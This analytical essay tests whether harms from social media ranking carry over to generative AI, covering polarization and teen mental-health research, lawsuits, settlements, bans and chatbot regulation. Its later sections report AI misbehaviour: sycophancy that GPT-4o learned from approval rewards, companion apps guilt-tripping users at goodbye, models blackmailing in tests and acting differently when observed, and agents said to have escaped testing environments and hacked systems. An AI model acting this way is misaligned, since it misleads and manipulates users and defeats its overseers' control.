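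In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (PNAS, 2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues tested whether slanted video recommendations change people's opinions. They built a copy of YouTube's interface, filled it with real videos on topics such as gun control and the minimum wage, and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. Some participants got balanced recommendations and others got slanted ones, including sequences designed to work like a rabbit hole. The slant affected what people watched but had little effect on their views on the policies. Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof now lies with people who say that recommendations polarize.

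That seems right for typical viewers. However, the experiments were short, and YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019 to show less borderline material, before researchers collected any of this data. Even if the algorithm rarely radicalized people after that change, it may have done so more often before. If it did, YouTube's change is also evidence against the idea that nobody could fix anything.

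### Young people's mental health

The case that social media did serious harm is strongest for teenagers. In surveys by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the share of high school students who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 28 percent in 2011 to 42 percent in 2021. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are the main cause. Skeptics say the correlations are tiny. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in teenagers' well-being.

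A correlation between social media use and unhappiness doesn't show which causes the other, since unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) addressed this problem by studying Facebook's gradual expansion to American colleges between 2004 and 2006. They compared students at colleges that had Facebook with students at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, and the researchers thought the most likely reason was that students compared themselves unfavorably with others.

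This study is some of the best evidence that social media harms the young, but it is also evidence that the algorithm isn't to blame for all of the harm. Facebook didn't introduce its News Feed until September 2006, and the students in the study were looking up each other's profiles themselves.

Experiments in which people quit social media point to a similarly small average effect. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. The Facebook effect would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The participants were adults, though the Instagram effect was concentrated among women under 25.

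Quitting social media removes friends, photos and notifications as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues tested the ranking alone by turning X's algorithm on or off, and found no significant difference in adults' well-being. To learn whether the same is true for teenagers on Instagram or TikTok, researchers would have to change only the ranking for months, which they could hardly do without the company's cooperation.

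Averages can hide severe harm to a few people, and the role of ranking is sometimes clearer in those cases. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide. In 2022 a British coroner concluded that online content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". The coroner also noted that algorithms had supplied some of the material without her asking, which could not have happened to someone searching profiles by hand in 2005.

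### What experiments on individuals miss

Defenders of the "first contact" argument have a good reply to these small measured effects. If ranking changes how politicians campaign and what newspapers publish, it also affects people in the control group, so comparing the two groups could miss part of the harm.

There is at least anecdotal evidence of this. Internal Facebook documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021 describe political parties in Europe complaining that the 2018 ranking formula had pushed them toward more negative posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50 to 80 percent. More negative campaigning would also have affected voters who never used Facebook.

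The effect of quitting a platform also depends on whether other people quit. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok for four weeks. On average, students wanted $59 to leave while their peers stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. An experiment that removes one person from a network therefore measures the benefit of quitting minus the harm of being left out, and may understate the network's harm to its users as a group.

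This reply explains how large harm could go undetected but doesn't show that there was any. For that, defenders need evidence about whole societies, and the existing evidence doesn't favor them much. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, compared 12 wealthy democracies over four decades. Hostility between parties grew fastest in the United States but fell in six of the countries, all of which had also taken up the internet. Social media can't have been enough to polarize a country by itself, though it may have made things worse where politics was already bitter, as in the United States.

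A network may turn hostile even without a ranking algorithm. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a network of 500 users, each played by a language model with a persona based on American survey data. The users could post, repost and follow each other, and no system trained to maximize engagement ranked their posts. The users still sorted themselves into partisan clusters, a few accounts got most of the attention, and posts by more extreme users spread further. Putting posts in chronological order spread attention more evenly but made the extreme users more prominent.

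Larooij and Törnberg trace this to reposting. People repost emotional posts, the writers gain followers, and those followers then see more from the same writers. But language models learned how partisans sound from text that includes years of posts written for ranked feeds, and they may exaggerate the traits of the people they simulate. The simulation also gave extra exposure to strangers' posts that others had reposted, which is a crude form of ranking. At most, it shows that networks can go bad without engagement-maximizing AI, but it doesn't show how much worse such AI makes them.

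### Courts, bans and a $17 billion settlement

Harris and Raskin also claimed that entanglement had prevented anyone from fixing social media. That was a fair description of the United States in March 2023, but it was out of date by the end of 2026.

American plaintiffs have brought thousands of cases since 2022 in a single federal litigation, according to Bansal's *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (2026). In March 2026 a state court jury in Los Angeles found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A day earlier a New Mexico jury had set a penalty of $375 million against Meta for harm to children. Meta has appealed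 the Los Angeles verdict and says it will appeal the New Mexico one. A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled with two teenagers, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

The Los Angeles verdict supports the "first contact" story less than it may appear to. US law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the lawyers attacked design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which loads more posts as the user reaches the bottom of the page. Neither feature is AI. Raskin devised infinite scroll in 2006 and has since said he regrets it. The jury also had to decide what had harmed one person, so its verdict doesn't show what has happened to a generation.

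The largest correction so far came in August 2026, about a week into a trial of four states' claims against Meta. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that Meta agreed with 52 attorneys general to pay up to $17.1 billion and change its apps for teenagers. Meta must limit teenagers' daily time and late-night access, hide like counts by default, offer a chronological feed and admit an independent auditor. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement does not resolve whether its apps caused harm. The full $17.1 billion is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

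Meta will pay about $5 billion of it only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and comparable payments. In that case, Meta will also extend the night-time block and tighten the daily limit. This contractual condition closely matches the race that Harris and Raskin described, since Meta will restrain itself further if its rivals have to as well. It also suggests that governments can do something about such a race.

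The settlement does much less to change how feeds are ranked. It leaves infinite scroll in place, and teenagers who want a chronological feed must choose it. X offered the same choice in 2023, and three quarters of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were on the algorithmic default when they joined the study. Other feed rules go somewhat further. Since 2023 the European Union has required the largest platforms to offer every user a feed that isn't based on profiling, and in 2024 New York and California passed laws against giving minors "addictive" feeds without a parent's consent. Most adults still get an engagement-ranked feed unless they choose another.

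In December 2025 Australia became the first country to ban under-16s from major platforms, and Meta has since removed more than 1.5 million accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Yet the country's internet regulator found that most teenagers were still on social media. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a similar result from a survey of 408 adolescents before the ban and three months into it. More than 85 percent of under-16s still used restricted platforms, some through fake accounts or a friend's account. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but did not fall among 12- and 13-year-olds.

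This is what we would expect from entanglement. Teenagers stay because their friends do, and a ban that most of them evade leaves them in the trap the college students described. Three months is early, though, and enforcement may improve. Reddit is challenging the law in Australia's highest court, while Britain, France, Spain and several other countries are moving toward similar laws.

Entanglement has made correction slow and expensive, but not impossible. For children, there seems to have been a partial correction, which began well over a decade after ranked feeds became normal. The means of correcting the political harms have been much more limited. The American settlements and the Australian ban leave adults' feeds unchanged, and nobody has yet shown how much of the damage those feeds did.

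## Does the lesson carry over to generative AI?

Harris and Raskin conceded that language models were "not even optimizing for anything particularly," which weakens the parallel with social media feeds. Most of the harms they expected come from people using the models' new capabilities. Voice cloning and automated scams, for example, are possible even with a model that follows its user's instructions perfectly.

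That leaves two inferences from feeds to chatbots, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that AI firms racing each other will hurt people, because social media firms did so in a similar race for attention. The second is that a chatbot tuned to a measurable stand-in for value will drift away from what users value, because feeds did when engineers tuned them that way.

### The race to intimacy

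Harris and Raskin expected the race for attention to become a "race to intimacy", won by whichever chatbot had the closest relationship with the user. Their example was Replika, a company that sells chatbot friends.

Many people now confide in chatbots. *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (Laine Perfas, 2026) cites a study in which more than a quarter of American adults, and nearly 40 percent of those under 50, used them for personal, emotional or social purposes. When the Pew Research Center asked more narrowly about emotional support, about one in ten respondents said they used chatbots for it. In the same survey, discussed in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026), 42 percent used chatbots to search for information. So there is a market for intimacy, but it is smaller than the market for search.

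The worst cases involve teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. The Center for Humane Technology gave her lawyers expert advice. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others. Like Meta's settlement, this one doesn't establish what caused the deaths. A chatbot's maker has less legal protection than a social network, because its own product generates the text.

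Harris and Raskin refined their account of AI companies' incentives in Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025). They said it was a mistake to treat profit as the only incentive, since many of these companies don't make a profit. They described a cycle in which a company launches an impressive model, attracts millions of users, uses those numbers to raise money, and spends it on chips and researchers for the next model. The users' conversations also become training data. This explains why a company would give an expensive product to children who can't pay for it, as they may remain users for life.

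There is some direct evidence that chatbot companies pursue engagement. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT had told staff to aim for 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on its free and cheapest paid plans in the United States, and said the ads would not influence the answers. Even if they don't, a company that sells advertising has a reason to prefer longer conversations.

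Companion apps have gone further. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied how six of them responded when users said goodbye (*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 2025). In more than a third of cases, the chatbot used a tactic such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. In experiments, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. One of the six, a wellness app, never used these tactics, so competition doesn't force every company to behave this way.

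Harris and Raskin's prediction was largely right for companion apps. It fits the biggest AI companies less well, because they also compete to sell tools for work.

### Why training on approval rewards flattery

Harris and Raskin conceded too much when they said that language models optimize for nothing in particular. A model first learns to predict text, but developers then train it on ratings of its answers, a step that Harris and Raskin compared in their talk to clicker training for dogs. These ratings are a proxy objective, as clicks are on social media.

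OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the training procedure. The company has the model write responses to a prompt, scores them using several weighted reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a bad business plan. In this invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 in users' thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer wins on quality alone. If OpenAI adds the user ratings at equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 1.4 to 1.2, and it wins whenever ratings have more than 0.6 times the weight of quality. Repeated over many prompts, this produces sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

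Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users found that the new version praised absurd business ideas, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model also fueled anger and urged impulsive acts.

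Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But it did well on standard tests, none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it based on those users' reaction. Their approval was poor evidence that the model was good for them, because its training had just made it better at winning approval.

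OpenAI began withdrawing the release three days after completing it on 25 April, while Facebook took years to correct its 2018 ranking formula. One likely reason for the difference is that users can't tell from their own feed what the ranking left out, but they can see a ridiculous compliment and post a screenshot of it. Milder flattery would be harder for them to catch.

jasmi.news argues that the episode wasn't a failure to control the model, because OpenAI could make it less obsequious and soon did. On this view, the conflict was between safety and product goals, and between what users approve of in the moment and what they would want on reflection. Events in August 2025 support this reading. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many people missed the older model that the company gave it back to paying subscribers within days. Better reward signals can reduce sycophancy, but a company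 that competes for users may not want to remove all of the warmth they have come to like.

### Where chatbots differ from feeds

Kotran points out that a chatbot answers a question, whereas a feed chooses for someone who hasn't asked for anything, and adds that AI companies build first for lawyers, bankers and other professionals, who need accurate answers. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) counters that companies design chatbots to give users an illusion of agency. Asking also doesn't protect people when they ask for reassurance. And chatbots no longer always wait for a question. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Pulse, which prepares a personal set of updates each morning.

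Subscriptions ought to help as well, because a company that charges a flat monthly fee gains nothing from an extra hour of chat and has to pay for the computing. But only about one in twenty ChatGPT users was paying in 2025. Subscriptions also reward companies for offering whatever people will keep paying for, which for some is companionship. When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, it did so for paying users.

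The philosopher Dan Williams thinks chatbots could reverse some of what social media did to politics. In a March 2026 essay, quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), he argues that social media shifted power from experts to the masses and that language models are a "technocratising force" that shifts it back. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, he builds on Dylan Matthews's idea that chatbots bring people's views of reality closer together. Chatbots can answer each person's particular doubts patiently and without condescension, which human experts often fail to do.

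Experimental evidence supports part of this. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Williams acknowledges that experts are often biased and wrong, and that language models might reduce the diversity of opinion, as Hvylya also reports. Sycophancy is another problem for the theory, since a chatbot that agrees with everyone will push people apart. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) sets reports of "AI psychosis", in which chatbots seem to feed users' delusions, against Williams's thesis. Owners can also steer their chatbots. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into X, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated things. Williams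 is most convincing about factual questions put to a model whose owner wants accurate answers. The evidence that social media feeds caused division is thin, so chatbots may have less damage to undo than he supposes.

The difference from feeds is more worrying with AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. They can run code and use other people's computers, while a recommender system can only choose among posts. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes The Atlantic's Toluse Olorunnipa on swarms of agents that escaped their testing environments in the summer of 2026 and carried out sophisticated hacking attacks. The history of feeds offers little guidance on this risk, because feeds never hacked into other systems.

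### How the talk's forecasts turned out

The talk predicted that "all content-based verification" would break in 2023, meaning that a voice, a face or a document would no longer show who someone was. This was roughly right about the technology but wrong about how quickly it would affect institutions. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues. Harris later described a call from a friend's mother, who had heard what sounded like her daughter crying that someone was holding her hostage. Yet banks kept operating, and in July 2025 Sam Altman warned that some still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity, even though the check had become unreliable.

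Harris and Raskin also said that 2024 would be "the last human election". They expected that people would still run for office, but as figureheads, and that whoever had more computing power would win. AI would write messages and test them across the whole population, and bots would spend years building relationships with voters to persuade them.

There is no good evidence that computing power has decided an election. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) reports that campaigns spent at least $137 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, and that the New York Times found Republicans and their allies had produced more than 80 percent of them. Kotran, who had expected deepfakes to set off a series of crises, quotes a report by Harvard's Ash Center that, as of late October, had found no standout case of deepfakes significantly misleading a group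 of voters.

The forecast about persuasion was much more accurate. The talk described an "AlphaPersuade" that would practice against itself until it could persuade better than any human. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

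Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to the talk's patient, secretive bots in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

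The two studies suggest that AI can be very persuasive when someone sits down to hear an argument, but has little effect when it slips politics into other conversations. Most voters don't sit down to hear arguments. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a political science preprint, predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news and that AI will have trouble durably changing public opinion at scale. Still, 21 points is a large effect, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that already use AI texting to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. If enough voters reply, the talk's forecast may still come true.

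### From "baby AI" to loss of control

Harris and Raskin had set aside the subject of an AI takeover in 2023, but by November 2025 Harris was using social media feeds to introduce it. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he described the AI behind social media as "a narrow misaligned AI that went rogue". He then argued that AI companies are really racing to automate AI research, not to provide chatbots, and that each fears losing would put it under the winner's power forever.

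Harris explicitly extended the argument from feeds to stronger systems in March 2026, when he said on The Great Simplification that a "little baby AI" had been enough to wreck democracies and create the most anxious and depressed generation of our lifetime. He listed newer dangers, including systems that blackmail people in tests and behave differently when they detect that they are being observed.

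The 2023 argument mainly compared two races between companies. This newer version compares weak AI with strong AI and relies more on the claim that ranking caused the damage, which is the least supported part of the case. Harris is also wrong that feeds "went rogue", because Facebook changed its formula when it wanted to and never lost control of the ranking. Anyone worried about losing control of AI needs evidence about newer systems, and the summer's escaped agents are much better evidence than Facebook.

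The documentary *The AI Doc*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, brought Harris's argument to cinemas in March 2026. According to Techdirt, Harris approached the producers after ChatGPT was released, and they decided to make AI their next subject after watching the 2023 talk. In the Techdirt review, Weiss-Blatt objects that the film casts Harris as the reasonable man between alarmists and enthusiasts and ends with his call to action. Harris's Center had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, for AI policy work and for coordinating the message of groups worried about that risk. The funding undermines the film's presentation of Harris as neutral, though it doesn't make him wrong.

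Weiss-Blatt also disputes some of the film's facts. One interviewee says that an Anthropic model learned to blackmail someone "on its own". Weiss-Blatt replies that researchers tried hundreds of prompts and put the model under heavy pressure to get that result. The correction is fair, but it became less reassuring once agents had misbehaved outside their tests. Another interviewee says that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt answers that laws on consumer protection, discrimination, privacy and much else already cover AI. That is true, but most of those laws apply only after something has gone wrong, whereas health inspectors can close a kitchen before anyone gets sick.

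### Whether society acted sooner this time

American states have moved faster on generative AI than they did on social media feeds. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT's release. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. A separate California law, in force since the same month, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind minors to take breaks and to have a plan for users who talk about suicide.

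New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these laws requires a company to show that a model is safe before releasing it, which was Harris and Raskin's main request in 2023. Congress had not passed any of the three major federal proposals by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

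The AI industry has also behaved differently. Mark Zuckerberg asked for new internet rules in 2019, fifteen years after founding Facebook. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

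Harris told Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) that the race changes once people fear everyone losing more than they fear losing to a rival. The lab leaders' statements suggest this has begun, but agreeing to slow down may be illegal. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors. If courts accept that argument, companies will need the government's help to coordinate as Harris and Raskin think necessary.

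OpenAI shelved its finished GPT-6.1 Astra model in September because it fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The company had failed to hold back GPT-4o over its behavior in 2025. This time it did hold a model back, but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, only a few weeks later, in mid-November.

Harris and Raskin wanted society to act before it became entangled with generative AI. Kotran reports that ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and that a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day. For chatbots, that opportunity has mostly passed, and the proposals to pace development are about future models.
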